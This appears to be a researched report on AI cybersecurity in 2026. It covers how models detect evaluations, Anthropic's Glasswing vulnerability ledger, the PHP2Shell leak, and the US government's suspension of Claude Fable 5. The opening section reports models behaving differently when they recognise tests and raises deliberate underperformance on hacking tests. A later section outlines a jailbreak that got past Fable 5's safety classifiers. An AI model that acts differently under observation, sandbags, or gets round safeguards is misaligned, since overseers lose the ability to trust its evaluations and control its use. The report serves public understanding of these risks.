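All of this depends on tests that the models increasingly recognise. OpenAI acknowledged that its models get better at this with each generation, because stronger ones more easily notice made-up data or obstacles that look contrived, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results are a poor guide to how it will act in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, which makes it more important to watch them while they work. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence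 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says that many of the properties that let humans oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model in the same line as Mythos Preview, tried to measure whether such suspicion changed the model's behavior. In 43% of the audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a real choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the change in behavior, so readers can't tell whether to trust the results more or less.

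OpenAI researchers compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Surprisingly, all six behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. According to Infobae, the models wrote that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. They often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in its material. The test and real sessions were only approximately matched, and six models is a small group.

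Even measuring a model's suspicion that it is being tested is difficult. In *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark for how well models spot tests, Souly and Kirk (2026) found that changing the model that produced the "real" comparison conversations could change which models ranked as most aware.

Hacking tests are less vulnerable than tests of behaviour to the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. A model searching for a hidden flag almost certainly knows it is in a test, but it still cannot fake the flag, so this objection does not undermine the results that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. However, a model could fail on purpose, and a developer would cite a low score to justify releasing a model to everyone.

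## Finding flaws faster than vendors can fix them: the Glasswing ledger and the PHP emergency

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public so that software makers could repair their code before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's public records now cover seven months of those repairs in open-source software, where fixes have fallen far behind the discovery of flaws. In October 2026, news of two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, spread before the fix was released.

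### More flaws on record, and the few that attackers use

The CVE catalogue took 18 and a half years to reach its first 100,000 entries, in April 2018. In 2026 it grew by 100,000 in 322 days, according to a count by the researcher Jerry Gamblin reported in Blaze Media's *A huge vulnerability* (2026). That is more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

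Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck found that this share has hardly changed. But the number of recorded flaws has doubled, which implies roughly 1,400 exploited flaws this year, up from fewer than 700 last year. The final figure may be higher, since attackers have had little time to work on the newest flaws. Defenders also can't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

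Large vendors are fixing far more flaws than they used to. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. In May of that year, Anthropic wrote that one Palo Alto Networks release had contained over five times the usual number of patches. These companies have paid engineers and access to the best models. Most open-source projects have neither, and the companies' own products contain a great deal of open-source code.

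### What the Glasswing ledger records

Anthropic searches open-source software itself and publishes a running account of the results. Each entry in its ledger starts as a "hash", a digital fingerprint of the flaw's details. Outsiders can later check the published details against the fingerprint, but they can't work out the flaw from it. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
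|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by those maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, called the results "a staggering failure". Garrity counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September.

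Those numbers are correct but give too bleak a picture. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", while 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The ledger's status probably lags because Anthropic holds back a flaw's details until its waiting period ends. Repairs are slow but continuing. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the broader figure at 421, so it rose by 208 in about two months.

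Garrity's argument about the quality of the findings is stronger. Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% applies only to the 17% of findings that outside firms checked, a sample that again leans towards the most serious. The rate also counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually know better than Claude which parts of their code an attacker can reach.

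VulnCheck also argues that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, when the general rate of 1.4% would predict about six. The shortfall could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project. Two cases are too few to show which. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement, and that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

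### The backlog arithmetic

Each week the backlog grows by the number of flaws reported, minus the number fixed. On 22 May, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's page, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. Comparing those totals with November's gives the pace over the 23 weeks between them:

- Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week.
- Maintainers fixed about 23 a week.
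- The backlog therefore grew by about 126 a week, from 1,499 to 4,458.

At 23 fixes a week, clearing November's backlog would take almost four years, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The same calculation for May gives a little over a year. A better model would lengthen the wait, because it would produce more reports without speeding up the fixes.

The true backlog is smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports that outside firms had not checked must be wrong. But even if all of them were wrong and every fix belonged to a checked report, 1,233 flaws would remain, or about a year's work. Maintainers also fix the worst flaws first, so a critical one should wait far less than the average.

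Anthropic calls human checking the "rate limiting step", and in October it moved some of that work to maintainers with a new scanner that lets them request a search of their code and sort through the results themselves. By then Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The November figure for unchecked reports is lower because Anthropic stopped counting the many that turned out to be duplicates of its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), though some maintainers had presumably already read them.

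Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that a huge number of programs use. VulnCheck examined 34 Anthropic reports about curl, of which the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

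### Why the waiting periods are under strain

Under coordinated disclosure, people who find a flaw report it to the vendor and customarily tell no one else for up to 90 days. Trail of Bits, a security firm, then publishes an unfixed flaw if the vendor has not tried to propose another date. The delay gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, and the deadline discourages the vendor from ignoring the report.

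Delaying disclosure works only if nobody else finds the flaw during the wait. If the chance that someone does is 2% each week, it is about 23% over 90 days. If better tools raise the weekly chance to 10%, it is 74% over 90 days and 36% over 30. These rates are invented, but such collisions do happen. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. OpenAI sets no deadline by default because it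 expects its models to find more complex bugs that take longer to fix.

Short deadlines suit flaws that many people could find, but don't provide anyone to write the fixes. Anthropic also promises not to send a project more reports than it can handle. If it keeps that promise, much of the backlog will stay with Anthropic instead of going to the maintainers, and the software will be just as vulnerable. OpenAI's policy is easier on volunteers but leaves users unknowingly exposed for longer. Paying for more maintainers would help under either policy.

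### PHP: two years of warning and 71 days of repair

PHP is free software that runs about 70% of websites whose server language can be identified. The PHP Foundation, which supports its development, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

When PHP runs out of memory while handling a web request, it stops and jumps straight to its clean-up routine. If it was halfway through building a piece of data, the clean-up code treats that data as complete. An attacker without an account can craft a request that exploits this mistake to run commands on the server. The other flaw could cause PHP to wrongly use information left over from one visitor's request while handling the next. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and together they became known as PHP2Shell.

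A developer working for the project noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024, while making fixes after an outside audit. ITmedia's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる”* (2026) reports that nobody had yet shown how to exploit it, and that each proposed fix risked breaking existing software or causing other problems. The project wanted consensus, couldn't choose between the proposals and left the problem unresolved. It has since called this an organisational failure.

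The security firm Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August one of its researchers showed that the old problem allowed a full takeover, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another way to attack it on 24 August. AI tools helped, but a human at Calif had decided where to look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

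PHP then made the repair its top priority and planned to release it on 22 October, 72 days after the first reports and within the customary 90 days. Under Anthropic's new timetable, details could have become public in September, even with the extension, unless Anthropic had made an exception.

### How the secret got out

PHP gave the patches in advance to Linux distributions and other suppliers so that their users could update as soon as the news broke. Each additional recipient made a leak more likely. Most of the times below are from the PHP Foundation's account, as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The Amazon observation comes from Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

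| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread online, with a wrong release time but no technical details |
| 19:30 | PHP announces the coming fix and moves it forward a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working, and copies circulate after it deletes the original |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the earliest of several working exploits |
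| 07:41 | Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software, releases packages that contain the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fixed versions |

One of the first leaks came from a self-employed consultant who posted the CVE numbers on Hacker News. The consultant later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The PHP Foundation was angrier with Chainguard, because attackers could study the fixed packages while most users still had no fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that the company had consulted other researchers and then released the fix to everyone, not only its customers. Amazon's observation suggests Chainguard was not the original source, since working exploits existed more than five hours earlier. The early release could still have helped attackers who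 had no exploit.

Amazon also runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and one server recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, three days before the public leaks. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw. Somebody may have leaked the details privately, or an attacker may have found the flaw independently.

### Sites go dark, and the attacks that followed

The UK's NCSC advised organisations that couldn't update to take their systems offline. A minister said 32 British government services were down, and several BBC news pages were unavailable or restricted, according to TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?*. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its guidance.

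The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down a hosting service used by its volunteers. It explained in *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia Cloud Services* (2026) that volunteers manage their own software there, so it couldn't guarantee that all of them had updated it, and one vulnerable project could endanger the rest.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by that night. By mid-November ITPro had reports of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, although the security firm Dream identified dozens of compromised firewalls. Check Point, another security company, traced attacks on its own products back to 30 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

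In the most serious known case, attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP. They then decrypted a stored password inside a US government-affiliated network and tried to get into every user's account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*. A firewall buyer may not have known that the product contained PHP. Under the EU's new rules, the firewall's maker, too, must report such an attack within 24 hours of learning of it.

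Some experts now think the threat was overblown, because an attacker must know the exact version and build of PHP on a server to take it over. Fast patching can't fully explain the low toll, since more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched in mid-November, according to Censys figures in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). The confirmed cases are probably an undercount, though, because one version of the attack copies passwords and keys from the server's memory without leaving a malicious program behind. Installing the patch doesn't stop an attacker from using credentials they already have. Shutting down for a day or two was a reasonable precaution given the evidence available on 21 October.

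On 19 November PHP fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, though they required unusual setups. The security firm Depthfirst found one of the critical flaws with AI models tuned for security work.

### What officials ask of software makers

The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which organisations face far more security updates in a short time than they are used to installing. During the PHP emergency, it advised organisations to find every place they used PHP and update it as soon as possible. That is hard for an organisation that doesn't know what the products it uses contain, so makers can help by supplying component lists and updates that don't break anything else.

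New Zealand's cyber centre advises software makers to search their own code with frontier models before each update. The flaws they find this way stay out of the backlog, because no customer is running the code yet. Makers can also delay a release until their engineers catch up, which an open-source maintainer with millions of users cannot do. But searching can't show that no flaws remain, and next year's model may well find more in the same code.

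### Proving that a flaw cannot occur

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole kind of flaw in a program because it covers every input within stated limits. Tests cover only the inputs they run, and even a 100-byte input has about 10^241 possible values, too many to try. A small, trusted program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof.

Such proofs used to take too much expert work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. On 22 October 2026, the day after PHP's emergency release, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable security proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at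 a much larger scale* (2026).

Their advantage over bug reports is that nobody has to judge whether Claude is right about each one, since the checker either accepts the proof or rejects it. People still have to check that the proven statement is the one they care about. In one of Anthropic's examples, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This guarantee has several limits:

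- It does not cover larger inputs.
- It does not cover programs that do several things at once, which can fail in ways that single-threaded ones don't.
- It applies to the test program, and a real application may use the library differently.
- It concerns memory errors only. The Glasswing ledger includes a critical flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an intruder bypass the login and become an administrator, and a program can have that flaw without ever mishandling memory.

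PHP2Shell did involve memory errors, but one of its flaws appeared only when PHP ran out of memory and the other only across successive requests. A proof would have had to cover those conditions to catch the flaws. Maintainers must also redo the affected parts of a proof when they change the code, so proofs best suit small, stable components, such as code that reads images or checks signatures. Proving a program the size of PHP secure would be a much larger job.

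## US government testing: voluntary agreements, then an order that took two models offline

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview and then withheld it, though no US law required either step. The federal government also tests frontier models before release, but only when developers provide them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that expanded this voluntary testing and disclaimed any compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later his commerce secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models.

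### What developers let the government test

The government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026 Congress had not given it permanent legal standing, so it works by agreement with developers and is vulnerable to political changes. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was its director for four days in spring 2026. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic.

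OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. These covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older deals to fit the new administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate the five developers' models before public release, test them again afterwards and do research with the companies. By 5 May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

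Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed. If an ordinary version refuses to write an exploit, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked it. The difference matters because a jailbreak or theft of the weights would expose any ability the safeguards were hiding. Testing without safeguards therefore estimates the worst that could happen if they failed. A separate test with the safeguards on measures how much effort an attacker needs to get past them.

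Staff from other agencies can take part in the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, presumably because answering some questions about weapons or cyberattacks requires information that the government won't share with a company.

Little of what CAISI has found is public. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but not their results, or whether any of them led a developer to change or delay a model. CAISI had published some reports, but in June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause them while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That month, Anthropic made one finding public, about the safeguards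 on its Claude Fable 5.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a stricter version on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer passed it to anyone else, and the signed order cut this to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

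The industry had good reason to fight over the length of the wait. AISI estimated in February that models' hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. Ninety days is nearly two-thirds of that period and 30 days is about a fifth, so the longer wait could have erased much of a developer's lead over its rivals.

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a scheme that works as follows:

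1. **Benchmarks.** Agencies including the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, develop classified tests of how well models can hack.
2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. **Access.** The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
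4. **Early users.** The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The period of up to 30 days comes before the trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no length for the period between the partners' release and the public one. It also has no step at which the government approves or rejects a model, and no provision for bad test results.

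Only hacking ability makes a model "covered", although CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to score just under the threshold. But secrecy prevents developers from working out whether their models are near the threshold, and outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats companies alike.

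Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for a further clause under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This only stops agencies from using that section as a basis for licensing, and another clause preserves whatever powers they already have under other laws. Under a third, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a company that felt the government had broken the spirit of the promise could not sue on it.

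The order also addresses the large number of vulnerabilities that AI tools were finding. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to stop several organisations from scanning the same code, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. That could spare open-source maintainers some duplicate and unchecked reports, but the order offers them little help with writing fixes. It tells the White House budget office only to see whether existing grants could support AI tools that find vulnerabilities, which would give maintainers more flaws to fix.

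According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), companies might volunteer because taking part early could earn them credibility with the national security agencies and a say in who becomes a trusted partner.

### A framework that only participants can read

The White House finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

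Some of the contents came out anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected accounts from people familiar with it:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but one source said that it clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk".
- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, so that officials do not waste time on early versions.
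- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and no single agency runs it.
- During the review the model sits in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and employees have limited use of it.

Nolan read the last point as applying to the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework would cover companies' internal use of new models, which most rules ignore and which often begins long before anyone else sees the models.

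The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Companies that release them disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a review that could delay a launch, but customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Some of the companies weren't sure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. A company can switch off a closed model or add safeguards after release, as Anthropic had done in June, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters most for open models. Still, including them would not have resolved the US government's main concern. The open models closest to the best American models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be very unlikely to volunteer their unreleased work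 to the NSA.

Smaller American developers had a different complaint. The White House generally left them and open-source companies out of its briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Few of them are likely to have a model that crosses the threshold soon, so the review itself should have little effect on them. But they cannot know where the threshold is, and their largest competitors commented on the rules.

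In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that keeping it secret would probably reduce public trust in the government. They also claimed that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews models, as quoted in Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

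A White House official had already told Axios in August that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some secrecy is reasonable, since foreign spies would want to know how the government stores unreleased models. That does not explain withholding the definitions, the list of agencies involved or how developers can object to a decision. The order classified only the benchmarks and the threshold. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

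### Three days on sale

The most important test of the voluntary approach came before the framework existed. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work, and released Claude Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used, to everyone.

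Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

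| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Friday 12 June | The government contacts Anthropic, and a directive arrives at 5:21 p.m. Washington time; Anthropic switches off both models for all customers |
| Sunday 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
| Monday 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
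| Friday 26 June | The department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The trouble began at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), a researcher there found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, told the administration about it.

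Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to send either model abroad or give it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches.

The directive did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Reddie notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it made the directive more visible. Still, on a Friday evening and under threat of prosecution, Anthropic would have taken a large risk by relying on users' own claims to be American. Its other models stayed available.

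### An export that never leaves the country

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict "emerging" technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Export controls were designed for things that cross a border, such as machine parts or blueprints. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Fable 5's weights stay on servers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud suppliers, and customers receive only the model's answers. Experts told Reuters that the export regulations do not control this kind of remote access, which puts the department's authority in doubt.

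The opposing view is that a foreign intelligence service that can use a model to find flaws in American software gains much of what it would gain by owning the weights. This is a good argument for Congress to extend the law, but a weaker argument that the law already covers such use. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the department later withdrew the controls, so the episode did not settle the question.

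### What the jailbreak could do

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic reported that Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had earlier said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

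Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If these results are correct, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon or the government could easily repeat the comparison, and both worked with the company on reviewing the report.

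The safeguards involved are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic sets them to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, which includes many harmless ones. It calls these extra blocks a safety margin and says the Amazon technique reached into the margin but not the dangerous abilities beyond it. A "universal" jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of harmful uses, would be more serious, but nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

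Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker can retry, and if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help with an attack. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

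According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the department that had imposed the controls, and Lutnick had already made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. Its work on a model's safeguards still did not stop him from issuing the directive. If the government did clear Fable 5 before launch, the clearance had no legal force and did not protect Anthropic.

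### The terms of the return

The 26 June decision covered only Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. Their foreign employees could use the model, as could Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the original directive had barred.

Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick gave three things that Anthropic had agreed to do, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

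- look for security risks in its models and deal with them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick's department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These conditions are vague, and the department would decide whether they applied.

Anthropic's own list was more specific. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with technical staff to help them. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research, take part in the new vulnerability clearinghouse, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry. It had already been doing some of this for nearly two years.

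It also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak goes well beyond what other available tools can do |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little skill or effort to turn it into an attack |
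| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique |

On this scale, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored low on capability gain. It could have scored high on ease, since asking a model to fix flaws in some code takes little skill. The proposal of 30 June did not include a method for combining the four scores or a threshold for withdrawing a model, and the government and Anthropic had disagreed about that threshold. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would apply to. Even so, an agreed scale would have given both sides a better basis for discussion on 12 June than a demonstration of a few minor flaws.

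### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

The government took a gentler approach with OpenAI, asking it in late June to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, suggested that this meant review was no longer voluntary.

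OpenAI's trusted access programme already gave selected customers more than the public got, but OpenAI had chosen those customers itself. Under the June order, the developer and the government were supposed to choose early users together, and the framework for doing so was still five weeks from completion. Altman's phrase suggests that in practice the government had a veto over individual customers. He said publicly that the arrangement wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal", but OpenAI went along with it and put off the full public launch.

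### Security measure or political pressure?

The administration and Anthropic were already in a dispute when the directive arrived. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the directive as further punishment. Dean Ball, who worked briefly in the administration, couldn't tell whether the directive was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security, and thought it "cartoonish" either way.

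Several details fit the theory that the directive was a punishment. It named only one company, even though other companies' models could apparently do what the jailbreak did. Anthropic says the letter did not explain the specific concern. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Officials then used an untried legal power, and they may well have acted partly out of irritation at his refusal.

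There is also a substantial case that the security concern was real. The warning came from Amazon, a partner of Anthropic with no evident reason to help the administration punish it. According to Reuters, officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report on the same letter published in The Straits Times, says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on technology that foreign militaries could use. Both accounts can be true if the letter named the danger without giving evidence that it was likely.

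Anthropic had helped create the fear. It had spent two months saying publicly that a Mythos model was too dangerous to release, then sold a version with safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. On the evening of 12 June, officials also couldn't be sure that the first bypass was as narrow as Anthropic said. A brief pause while experts checked would have been defensible.

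The directive was a poor way to impose such a pause, however. It left American criminals free to use the model, and a jailbreak works equally well for them. It also took a new tool away from defenders. The security leaders who wrote on 14 June made this objection, and *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports their warning against taking the best capabilities from defenders while adversaries advance. Meanwhile, anyone could still download Kimi K2.7.

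The treatment of OpenAI is probably the best evidence about motive, since the administration had no comparable quarrel with it. OpenAI also had to hold back a model, which suggests that officials were worried about the technology and not only about Anthropic. But the government made its request to OpenAI before launch and two weeks after the directive, when it had reason to look even-handed. Anthropic received an order backed by threats of prosecution, three days after launch. A real security worry most likely started the episode, and the bad relationship with Anthropic most likely made the response harsher than it needed to be, though the evidence for the effect of the relationship is circumstantial.

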